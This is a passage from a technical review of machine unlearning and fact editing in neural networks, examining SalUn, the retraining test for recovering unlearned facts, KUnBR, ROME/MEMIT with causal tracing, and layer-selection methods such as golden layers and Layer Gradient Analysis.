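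They then tested whether the forgotten class was still recognisable from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, they averaged the features of five images from that class and checked how often other images of the class lay nearest to this average. The success rate was 93.2% with the saliency mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% without a mask, compared with 41.5% for a model trained from scratch without the class. Equivalence tests placed the differences between the three conditions within five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the same measure was too noisy to be conclusive, but linear probes showed equivalence on both datasets.

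Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to the concentration of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, before they applied any mask, the last two of the network's four stages and the final classifier held about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set and about 95% on the retain set. These similar figures are a real example of the missing-baseline problem, because we can learn little about the class to be forgotten from where the gradient lies.

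The 92% figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. By the standard dimensions of ResNet-18, those parts of the network hold about 94% of its weights, so even a uniform gradient would appear to concentrate there. Squaring can also exaggerate differences compared with the L1 norm used for knowledge density. If two layers have the same number of weights and every gradient in the second is three times as large, the second layer's share is 75% under the L1 norm but 90% after squaring.

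The figures also suggest that saliency masks for different classes overlap only slightly more than chance, although the authors say the masks overlap heavily and are therefore not specific to a class. Two masks that each contain half the weights would share 50% of their weights by chance, and the masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes shared about 57%. Even though the masks selected largely different weights, a random selection worked just as well. A score can therefore respond to the particular data it receives without identifying weights that matter for forgetting.

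The researchers also froze the last stage and the classifier and trained only the earlier stages, which hold 24.8% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and linear probes could still identify the class almost as well as after SalUn. Forgetting at the output therefore did not require changing the stage where most of the gradient was. Where they trained did affect some internal measures. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-average test recovered the class in 59.0% of cases after early-stage training and in 25.5% after SalUn. The SalUn result matched that of the model trained without the class.

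Habbati and colleagues did not test transformers or language models, and their target was a class of images rather than a set of facts. The layers of LLaMA3-8B all have the same number of weights, so layer size can't explain differences in their densities. The same two controls would be easy to apply to LLaMA3-8B by computing the density on a retain set and by training randomly chosen blocks instead of the densest ones.

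## Does unlearning the densest layers remove knowledge more thoroughly?

Guo, Wen and colleagues designed KUnBR to remove facts that other unlearning methods only hide. They use knowledge density to choose blocks of layers, train each block inside an otherwise unchanged copy of the model, and then test whether retraining brings the facts back. Usually far fewer facts return than with the comparison methods. It is less clear whether choosing blocks by density explains this result, because the density score has very little influence on which blocks are chosen in the published experiments.

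### The retraining test

The test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact to forget is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed it only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

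$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning process. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much knowledge unlearning leaves in a real language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as when Pac-Man came out and when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. After unlearning both sets, they fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. If fine-tuning on T restores the answers in V, the weights must still have held those answers after unlearning.

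Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger divided each dataset into five parts of 157 four-choice questions, and used four parts for retraining and one for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, so that success would not depend on the question format. For the attack, they tried six learning rates over six epochs (passes through the data) and kept the best result. The final score is a ratio:

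$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining}}$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise accuracy too.

Deeb and Roger tested Gradient Difference, RMU (which disturbs the activations that harmful prompts produce in some layers) and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three. The datasets covered the years of historical events, the MMLU exam, and WMDP-Deduped, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the Years dataset, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten answers.

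An attacker may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without any of the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a model trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%.

Invented facts gave a different result. For the Random Birthdays dataset, Deeb and Roger generated names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Gradient Difference and training on incorrect answers had recovery rates below 35%. In an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally contained some names twice with different birth years, retraining did bring the facts back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easy to reverse, and they recommend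 testing unlearning on knowledge from pretraining.

### How a few layers could hide a fact

If the facts are still in the weights, something must keep them out of the answers. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the components responsible. They unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They then restored parts of the original model in windows of five layers. In the MLPs, they restored either the neurons' activations or their value vectors, and in a third experiment they restored the attention outputs. They measured success by how closely the logits returned to those of the original model:

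$$\text{recovery score} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after restoration}}{\text{squared error before restoration}}$$

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect at any depth, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the MLP activations in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, even when the other two components stayed in their unlearned state. Under the same condition, restoring the attention outputs brought the score to only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it.

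Guo, Wen and colleagues cite this study by Hong and colleagues as evidence that unlearning modifies only a small subset of layers, which they call cover layers. The study doesn't quite show that, and it did not count how many layers had changed. A neuron's activation depends on its key and on the vector that reaches it, so new weights anywhere below the last layers can change the activations there. Late MLPs also act almost directly on the logits, so restoring their activations would probably bring the logits closer to the original whichever layers had changed.

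Deeb and Roger deliberately trained facts into one half of a model's layers and ran unlearning on the other half. They first froze the second half and trained the first on invented birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half, so the weights that had learned the facts could not change, and ran Gradient Difference on the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and was 82% on the birthdays to keep. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. This artificial case shows that later layers can hide facts stored in earlier ones, and that the retraining test can expose this. It is unclear how often ordinary unlearning works this way.

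KUnBR also depends on the claim that cover layers stop the unlearning gradient from reaching the knowledge beneath them. The toy model shows that this can happen. Suppose a neuron in layer 2, with key (0, 0, 1, 0) and value (0, 0, −1, 0), reads the "German" entry and subtracts that amount from it. Any small change to neuron A in layer 1 then cancels out, so A's gradient is zero and further training does not change the stored link.

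Other covers do not have this effect. The neuron we added to layer 2 in the first section responds to Merkel rather than to the "German" entry, and it lowers the probability of "German" to 4%. The residual stream still carries the training signal past it to layer 1, and the size of the gradient on A's "German" value grows from 0.27 to 1.54. Guo, Wen and colleagues infer the obstruction from the failure of other methods, and they report no gradient measurements that would show which kind of cover real models develop.

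### Training one block at a time

KUnBR tries to get around the covers by training each block in a model that has none. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train all the weights with Gradient Difference as a warm-up.
2. Compute the block densities and select the highest-ranked blocks, ignoring any that contain one of the last two layers.
3. Copy one selected block from the warmed-up model into the same position in the original model, and freeze all the other layers there.
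4. Run Gradient Difference on this hybrid, so that only the inserted block changes.
5. Return the block to the warmed-up model and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next one.

For LLaMA3-8B with the default settings, the hybrid has 28 original layers and four from the warmed-up model. It doesn't include any covers that formed in other layers during the warm-up, and the frozen layers can't form new ones. All the forgetting therefore has to happen in the inserted block, so Guo, Wen and colleagues expect that block to lose more of its knowledge.

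But the inserted block can also learn to suppress knowledge that remains in other layers. Suppose layer 2 of the toy model is the inserted block and layer 1, which holds the link from Merkel to German, is frozen. Layer 2 has no link to delete, so training can only teach it to suppress the answer. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen halves had the same structure, and training suppressed the birthdays without removing them. Insertion prevents the other layers from learning to suppress knowledge, but it doesn't ensure that the trained block deletes it.

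This also complicates the retraining test, because the finished model combines several blocks that each learned to lower accuracy on its own. If some of them did so by suppressing knowledge, retraining has to undo several overlapping suppression mechanisms instead of one. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge when a model hides each fact in a separate place, such as a different layer. KUnBR trains every block on the whole forget set, so there is no obvious reason it would hide facts one by one. Still, several overlapping mechanisms might resist retraining better than one, and a low score could then mean that the knowledge was thoroughly hidden rather than removed.

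### Results on LLaMA and Zephyr

Guo, Wen and colleagues tested KUnBR and five other methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta, using Deeb and Roger's four datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on the forget set after unlearning and then after retraining. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model and dataset | Original | Gradient Difference | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 64.9 → 80.2 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
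| LLaMA, WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| LLaMA, Years | 63.2 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 54.7 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 16.5 → 28.0 |
| Zephyr, Random Birthdays | 96.1 | 32.5 → 46.5 | 26.8 → 47.1 |
| Zephyr, WMDP-Deduped | 59.2 | 26.8 → 52.2 | 23.6 → 42.7 |
| Zephyr, Years | 56.3 | 26.0 → 58.9 | 25.3 → 28.5 |
| Zephyr, MMLU | 54.7 | 34.4 → 48.4 | 19.1 → 34.4 |

The Years results for LLaMA show the difference most clearly. Gradient Difference and KUnBR both reduce accuracy to 25.9%, so they would look equally effective in a test without retraining. After retraining, accuracy rises to 68.3% with Gradient Difference but only to 36.0% with KUnBR. KUnBR also beats the best of the five other methods, which is not always Gradient Difference, on every LLaMA dataset by 11 to 30 percentage points after retraining.

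KUnBR's lead is less consistent on Zephyr. It is 28 points on Years but only 5 on WMDP-Deduped, where training on incorrect answers comes second. On Random Birthdays, Gradient Difference ends with slightly lower accuracy than KUnBR. Deeb and Roger average their own accuracies over two runs and estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points. By that standard, the Random Birthdays result would count as a tie, and the lead on WMDP-Deduped is uncertain.

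Retraining raised Gradient Difference's accuracy on Years above the original model's 63.2%, which suggests that retraining made the model better at answering the questions as well as restoring its access to the facts. Deeb and Roger's ratio corrects for this effect. Guo, Wen and colleagues instead report the rise in accuracy, and give no figure for the original model after retraining. A small rise can make a method look effective even if it barely unlearned anything. NPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers, gains 7.0 points on LLaMA's Random Birthdays, the same as KUnBR, but it goes from 71.3% to 78.3%.

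The Random Birthdays baseline also looks weak. With Llama 3 8B, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate below 35% for Gradient Difference on the corrected dataset, which implies an accuracy below 35% after retraining. In the KUnBR comparison, accuracy after retraining is 80.2% for Gradient Difference and 43.9% for KUnBR. Part of the reason may be that Gradient Difference had lowered accuracy only to 64.9% before retraining. The KUnBR paper lists one set of training settings per method, whereas Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of unlearning to get low accuracy on the forget set without much harm elsewhere. A better-tuned baseline could shrink the gap on this dataset, though probably not on Years or WMDP-Deduped, where Gradient Difference had already brought accuracy close to chance.

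KUnBR's 16.5% accuracy on MMLU with LLaMA is too low to be explained by missing knowledge alone. If the test set had 157 questions, as in Deeb and Roger's design, the model got about 26 right, while guessing would get about 39 right on average. Guessing would produce a score this low only about once in a hundred tries. A model that avoids right answers must still have some information about which ones they are. Avoidance is expected from the method that trains on incorrect answers, which likewise falls to 18.3% on Years.

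A less interesting explanation is that the model favours one answer letter that happens to be right less often than the others. After retraining, KUnBR scores 28.0%, close to guessing, so any remaining information was hard to recover. But under Deeb and Roger's definition, no trace of the right answer can remain in the weights, and a score well below chance is a reason to suspect that one does.

### Damage to other abilities

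Retraining can also fail to restore the knowledge because unlearning has damaged the model's general abilities. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to make general performance collapse. In their experiments, they recovered the knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt.

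KUnBR seems to avoid the collapse. Guo, Wen and colleagues measured reasoning, factual knowledge, truthfulness and fluency after unlearning each dataset. On reasoning, KUnBR scored between 40.1 and 41.2, much like Gradient Difference, while NPO and training on incorrect answers fell below 6 on three of the four datasets. On TriviaQA, the test of factual knowledge, KUnBR beat Gradient Difference every time, usually by a few points or less. The comparison doesn't include the original model's scores, so it shows which method did less damage but not how much damage KUnBR did.

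The largest advantage, 56.4 against 42.6 on TriviaQA after unlearning Years, is also the least certain, because all four of KUnBR's scores for that dataset are identical to RMU's. Two very different methods are unlikely to produce the same four numbers, so one row may be a copying error.

KUnBR took 17 minutes to train on the Years dataset using one GPU, compared with 20 for Gradient Difference and 9 for RMU. It was also somewhat more resistant than Gradient Difference to prompts designed to draw out the forgotten answers.

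### What the ablations change

Guo, Wen and colleagues removed the warm-up and the re-insertion in turn to see which parts of KUnBR matter. These are the LLaMA accuracies after retraining.

| Dataset | Full KUnBR | Without warm-up | Without re-insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | 43.9 | 54.1 | 80.2 |
| WMDP-Deduped | 38.8 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| Years | 36.0 | 36.7 | 68.3 |
| MMLU | 28.0 | 40.7 | 57.6 |

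The warm-up makes a large difference on WMDP-Deduped and almost none on Years. Re-insertion appears to matter more, but the last column is the Gradient Difference baseline, which also lacks the blocks and the density ranking, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

Guo, Wen and colleagues also weight the retain set differently, at 0.1 for KUnBR and 1 for Gradient Difference, so KUnBR's objective favours forgetting much more strongly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Deeb and Roger could often recover the facts even after unlearning with no retain loss. Running Gradient Difference with a weight of 0.1 would show how much of the gap the weight explains.

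### How much the density score decides

In one experiment, Guo, Wen and colleagues compared four ways of selecting blocks to train: by density, near the output, near the input, and treating all blocks alike. Over eight epochs, selecting by density lowered accuracy on the forget set the most. Training near the output hardly lowered it, training near the input lowered it slightly, and treating all blocks alike lowered it a little more than either.

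That experiment measured accuracy after unlearning, without retraining. On Years, Gradient Difference and KUnBR had equal accuracy before retraining but differed by 32 points after it, so accuracy before retraining doesn't reliably show how thoroughly a method removes knowledge. The published comparison also doesn't specify the model or dataset.

The differences are also puzzlingly large, because under the default settings density only decides which of seven blocks to omit. Six blocks chosen from the input end would therefore share at least five with KUnBR's selection. Either swapping one block has a large effect, or the alternatives trained fewer blocks and the comparison confounds which blocks were trained with how many.

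Guo, Wen and colleagues also varied the number of blocks and the share they trained, using the Years dataset. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning and after retraining.

| Blocks in the model | 25% selected | 50% selected | 75% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1 → 25.9 | 23.4 → 45.6 | 23.4 → 25.9 |
| 8 | 23.4 → 44.9 | 20.9 → 30.4 | 24.1 → 31.6 |
| 16 | 25.0 → 24.7 | 30.4 → 50.0 | 38.6 → 15.2 |
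| 32 | 25.0 → 23.4 | 34.8 → 50.0 | 53.8 → 29.1 |

With four blocks, training only the densest one leaves accuracy at 25.9% after retraining. Adding the second densest raises it to 45.6%, and adding the third brings it back to 25.9%. It is hard to find a distribution of knowledge across layers that would produce this pattern. The result for the default setting, eight blocks with 75% selected, doesn't match the main result for either model, which suggests results vary between runs or the setup differed.

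If KUnBR excludes the last block before ranking, then with four blocks and 75% selected it trains all three remaining blocks. Density then has no effect on which blocks are trained, yet accuracy after retraining is lower than with the default setting.

Two cells in the last column give reason to doubt the test. With 32 blocks, the model still answered 53.8% of the questions correctly after unlearning, so it clearly still held many of the facts. Retraining on related facts then lowered its accuracy to 29.1%. That low final score can't mean that unlearning removed the knowledge. Retraining may have damaged the model or used an unsuitable learning rate, and the same problem could make other settings look more robust than they are.

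Testing density directly would take little time. There are only seven ways to choose six blocks from seven, and at 17 minutes each, training all of them would take about two hours, not counting the retraining tests. Any two of these selections share five blocks, so the choice would depend more on the density score if only two of the seven blocks were selected. KUnBR ended at 44.9% with its two densest blocks, but there is no result for two random blocks to compare this with.

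## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Causal tracing can show where a model carries a particular fact, but this barely helps in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues found this in 2023 using the editing methods that causal tracing had inspired, and newer results on other models are consistent with this. The choice of layer does matter, but a layer that works well for one fact usually works well for the others, wherever tracing locates them.

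### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes only the second MLP matrix, $W_2$, in one layer. It treats this matrix as a key-value memory, with the MLP's whole activation vector as the key. ROME takes three steps to make a model answer "English" when asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

1. It finds her key, $\mathbf{k}_*$, by placing 50 short random texts before her name and averaging the MLP's activations at the name's last token.
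2. It keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output at that token, $\mathbf{v}_*$, that makes the model answer "English". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Angela Merkel is a" close to what they were, so that the rest of her identity survives.
3. It changes $W_2$ so that her key now returns the new value, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

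The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W_2 + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W_2\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

The change is a rank-one update, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. The column is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The row determines which keys trigger the change. The matrix $C$ sums $\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top}$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions other subjects use.

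In layer 1 of the toy model, Merkel's key is (1.6, 0), because only neuron A responds to her, and Gates's is (0, 1.6). The MLP currently adds 1.6 to "German" for Merkel. To make the MLP add 1.6 to "English" instead, the formula changes neuron A's value from "German" to "English" and leaves neuron B's value as it is, so nothing changes for Gates.

The matrix $C$ matters when keys overlap. Suppose Helmut Kohl's key is (1.6, 0.8), and the sample contains only Kohl and Merkel. An update that used Merkel's key directly would change Kohl's output by the same amount as hers. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns her key into a multiple of (1, −2), whose dot product with Kohl's key is zero, so his answer stays the same. A real layer handles far more subjects than its keys have entries, so the correction can reduce this interference but not remove it.

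The second step matters to the dispute about localisation because the search for $\mathbf{v}_*$ runs through the whole model and accepts any output that produces the new answer. If another layer also adds "German", the search finds a value strong enough to outweigh it. The procedure therefore doesn't require the old fact to be stored in the edited layer.

### Why tracing chose the layers

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, can insert thousands of facts at once by solving a similar least-squares problem for all of them together. It also spreads the edit over several adjacent layers, so each layer supplies only part of the change to the name's vector. According to Hase and colleagues, this spreading is the only difference from ROME when MEMIT edits a single fact.

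Both methods need someone to choose which layers to edit, and their designers used average tracing effects to choose them. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they made layer 6 the default for ROME, and the two methods' edits all fall within layers 4 to 9.

Meng and colleagues also intended the edits to test their theory. Inserting a new fact that persisted under rephrasing, without changing facts about other subjects, would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores associations. On 10,000 questions from ZSRE, a standard set of short factual questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. Generalising to paraphrases was harder, and the fine-tuned model gave the new answer to only 47.2% of them.

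### Tracing effects against edit success

When Hase and colleagues traced facts one at a time instead of averaging across them, they found that many facts in GPT-J had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. But ROME and MEMIT could still edit these facts, so the researchers asked whether a fact is easier to edit at a layer where its own tracing effect is large.

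They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), always starting from the original model. Success was the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

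An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 95% scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. The tracing effect is the largest effect, at any token, of restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked, if anything, slightly worse for facts that were traced to that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

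They then pooled all the edits and used linear regression to predict the rewrite score. The table shows how much of the variance each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

When the regression already included which layer was edited, adding the strength of the tracing effect at that layer for each fact increased the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points.

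### How the layer can matter when the fact's location does not

These two findings are compatible because they concern separate questions. The regression gives each layer one average score, shared by all facts, and then tests whether the tracing effect predicts how scores for individual facts differ from that average. Here is an invented example with two facts.

| Fact | Tracing peak | Edit at layer 6 | Edit at layer 17 | Edit at layer 28 |
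|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel's mother tongue | Layer 6 | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| City of the Space Needle | Layer 17 | 99% | 97% | 0% |

The edited layer predicts every score perfectly. The two facts peak in different places, but both are easiest to edit at layer 6, so knowing where they peak does not improve the prediction.

The real data probably looked much like this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. From the published prediction errors, we can calculate a total score variance of about 0.10. If ROME scored 98% at eight layers and zero at the ninth, that difference alone would produce a variance of 0.095. So the 94.7% figure seems to reflect mainly ROME's failure at layer 28.

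ROME fails when it edits the last layer, but the reason has nothing to do with where facts are stored. ROME changes the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name, and after the last layer there is no attention to carry that change to the final token, where the model produces its answer. For ROME, then, "the choice of layer matters greatly" means little more than that editing the last layer doesn't work.

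The weak correlation at layer 6 also appears on measures with more room to vary, so it is not explained only by nearly every edit there succeeding, which would leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict. For success on paraphrases, the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance after ROME edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 XL, with ZSRE questions, with a wider tracing window, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

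They also considered whether facts are spread across so many layers that any edited layer holds part of them. To test this, they examined the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the choice of edited layer explained 92.7% of the variance in editing success, and tracing effects explained another 0.2 percentage points.

### Five versions of the editing problem

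Causal tracing starts from a noised subject and measures how far the right answer recovers, while ROME starts from a clean prompt and installs a wrong answer. Because of such differences, Hase and colleagues designed four more editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers under a limit on how far any weight could move. The last column shows, in percentage points, the most that the tracing effect added to the explained variance with any of the four methods. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

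| Problem | Subject | Goal | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 |

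The traced location made almost no difference to erasure, the version of editing closest to unlearning. One might expect location to matter most there, since the goal is to remove something the model already has. With ROME, the edited layer alone explained 85.7% of the variance in erasure, and adding the tracing results raised this to 85.8%. However, the score only measures how far the probability of "Spain" falls, so an edit that hides the fact can score as well as one that deletes it. The result therefore doesn't show whether editing at the traced location would remove the fact more thoroughly.

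Fact forcing has little practical use, but it matches causal tracing in its input, target and direction. Here the tracing effect helped a little, explaining another 2.7 percentage points of the variance when fine-tuning changed one layer and 3.2 when it changed five. The layer already explained 63% to 70% of the variance, so these gains are about 9% of what was left. With ROME the gain was only 0.3 points. After comparing the five problems, the researchers attributed the improvement to the noised subject. The target answer and the direction of the change made little difference.

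They do not explain why even this close match gained so little. One likely reason is that tracing restores a vector the model had already computed, whereas editing changes weights. A restored vector can help only if it contains the answer, but weights can be trained to produce "Spain" from a noisy input in any layer whose output still reaches the final token, even if that layer had nothing to do with Spain before.

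### Three explanations

The first explanation, from Hase and colleagues, is that an edit can override the contributions of other layers. ROME's search for $\mathbf{v}_*$ is well suited to overriding them.

This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but the two teams disagree about the supporting evidence. Both appear to cite the same 2021 study of layer swapping by Zhao and colleagues, one to claim that exchanging layers changes a model's behaviour very little, and the other to claim that arbitrary swaps damage it greatly. The two readings are compatible if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless and swapping distant ones is not. In that case, only neighbouring layers would be interchangeable places for an edit.

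The second explanation from Hase and colleagues is that tracing and editing answer different questions, so tracing can be correct and still not help with choosing a layer. It did help with choosing a token, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, which tracing had singled out, than at other tokens. (Guo, Syed and colleagues have since argued that the fault lies with tracing, and that a method aimed at fact lookup does find better places to intervene.)

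Hochman and colleagues make a third proposal. They found that a name has to pass through several layers before the model can retrieve an attribute, and they suggest that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at one of these necessary stages, which need not be the one that holds the fact. They did not test this interpretation by editing. It would explain why edits to early layers work well, but it is harder to reconcile with ROME's scores above 96% at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J. Those scores would fit only if the name still needed processing that late, and most evidence places the end of lookup much earlier. An edit at that depth more likely works as the override explanation describes, by writing the new answer into a finished vector just before attention reads it.

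### Fixed layers that suit almost every fact

If a fact's location has so little influence, editing at one layer should work for nearly all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B using R-ROME, a version of ROME that handles a series of edits better. On five datasets, they edited each fact at every layer and recorded which layer worked best. They then compared these per-fact layers with the "golden layer", the single layer that worked best on average.

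On ZSRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent (a set of recent facts), the fixed golden layer's accuracy on the edited prompts was at most 2.3 percentage points below that of the individually chosen layers, and often within one point. The gap was larger on WikiBio, which requires longer biographical statements, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma. The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of 15 comparisons.

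These gaps are also an upper limit on how much localisation could help, even with a perfect method for predicting each fact's best layer. The limit is generous because each fact's best layer was picked from dozens of attempts after seeing the results.

The name "golden layer" suggests one special place, but the best layer varied between datasets (layers are counted from 0).

| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
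|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | 19 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 32 layers | 10 | 13 | 12 | 19 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B, 48 layers | 18 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

In LLaMA, the best layer ranged from 4 to 19, but the exact choice hardly mattered. On WikiRecent, for example, layer 12 scored 97.8% and layer 19 scored 97.9%. A wide range of layers seems to work about equally well, so which one scores highest is probably arbitrary. Datta and colleagues also note that several layers can be near-optimal. When a layer was chosen using a different dataset, it scored on average only 1.8 points lower than one chosen using examples from the dataset being tested. Gemma on WikiBio was again an exception. The layer chosen using WikiBio examples had 85.2% accuracy, while the one chosen using CounterFact examples had 68.1%.

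The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. In Gemma, success on paraphrases peaked at layer 40 for both datasets that measure it. In GPT-2 XL, editing layer 47, the last layer, disturbed unrelated answers least, presumably because an edit there changes almost nothing. Hase and colleagues had found a similar conflict in GPT-J, where editing later layers generally did less damage to the model's other knowledge of the subject but was worse by most other measures.

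### Layer Gradient Analysis

Trying every layer is expensive, so Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which predicts a golden layer without making any edits. For each prompt $Q_i$ in a small sample, it computes two gradients, one for the model's old answer $K_i$ and one for the new answer $K_i'$. The score of layer $L$ is the sum of their inner products over the MLP's weights $\theta_L$:

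$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

The method discards layers with outlier scores, then picks the highest-scoring layer that remains. LGA scores a layer highly when two gradients are both large and point in similar directions, whereas knowledge density uses only the size of one gradient.

The idea is that a good layer should respond both to the knowledge an edit replaces and to the knowledge it installs. Datta and colleagues support this with a derivation. Let $\delta$ be the wanted fall in the loss on the new answer, and $G$ the norm of the largest old-answer gradient in any layer. To a first approximation, the smallest sufficient change to layer $L$ satisfies

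$$\lVert\Delta\theta_L\rVert \le \frac{\delta\,G}{\phi_L}$$

so a high score guarantees that a small change is enough. But the same derivation gives the size of this change exactly, as $\delta$ divided by the norm of the new answer's gradient. If the aim is a small change, the old answer's gradient is unnecessary.

The bound also needs $\phi_L$ to be positive, and for a fact the model knows there is reason to expect the opposite. In the toy model, the gradient on neuron A's "German" and "English" entries is (−0.27, 0.27) for the old answer and (1.33, −1.33) for the new one. Their product is −0.72, because whatever makes "German" more likely makes "English" less likely. Layer 2, where the backup neuron is idle, has a score of 0, so LGA would choose it. More generally, for a one-token answer, the product of the two gradients at the logits is

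$$\sum_t p_t^2 - p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}$$

The sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability, so this is negative whenever the old answer is the model's top prediction. The signs can change deeper in a real network, where "German" and "English" share many directions. Multi-token answers and facts the model doesn't know complicate the sum further. The formula may therefore work for a different reason than the one given.

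An ablation on WikiBio is consistent with this. Using only the size of the new answer's gradient matched the full method's results in LLaMA and Gemma. The old answer's gradient helped only in GPT-2 XL, where it raised the overall score from 49.4% to 73.3%.

### Does it beat causal tracing?

The most informative comparison used ZSRE and included randomly chosen layers. Each figure below averages four percentages: success on the edited prompt, success on a paraphrase, unrelated answers that stayed the same, and success on questions that follow from the new fact. The last column shows the score for the best fixed layer, chosen after seeing the results.

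| Model | Three random layers | Causal tracing | LGA | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72.4 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

For GPT-2 XL, the paper's own overall scores for the first three columns are about 10 points lower, but in the same order. LGA scored highest of the practical methods in all three models, though its lead over causal tracing was only 0.7 to 3.1 points. In Gemma, the lead came with more side effects. Accuracy on the edited prompts rose from 85.8% to 95.4%, while the stability of unrelated answers fell from 94.2% to 77.4%.

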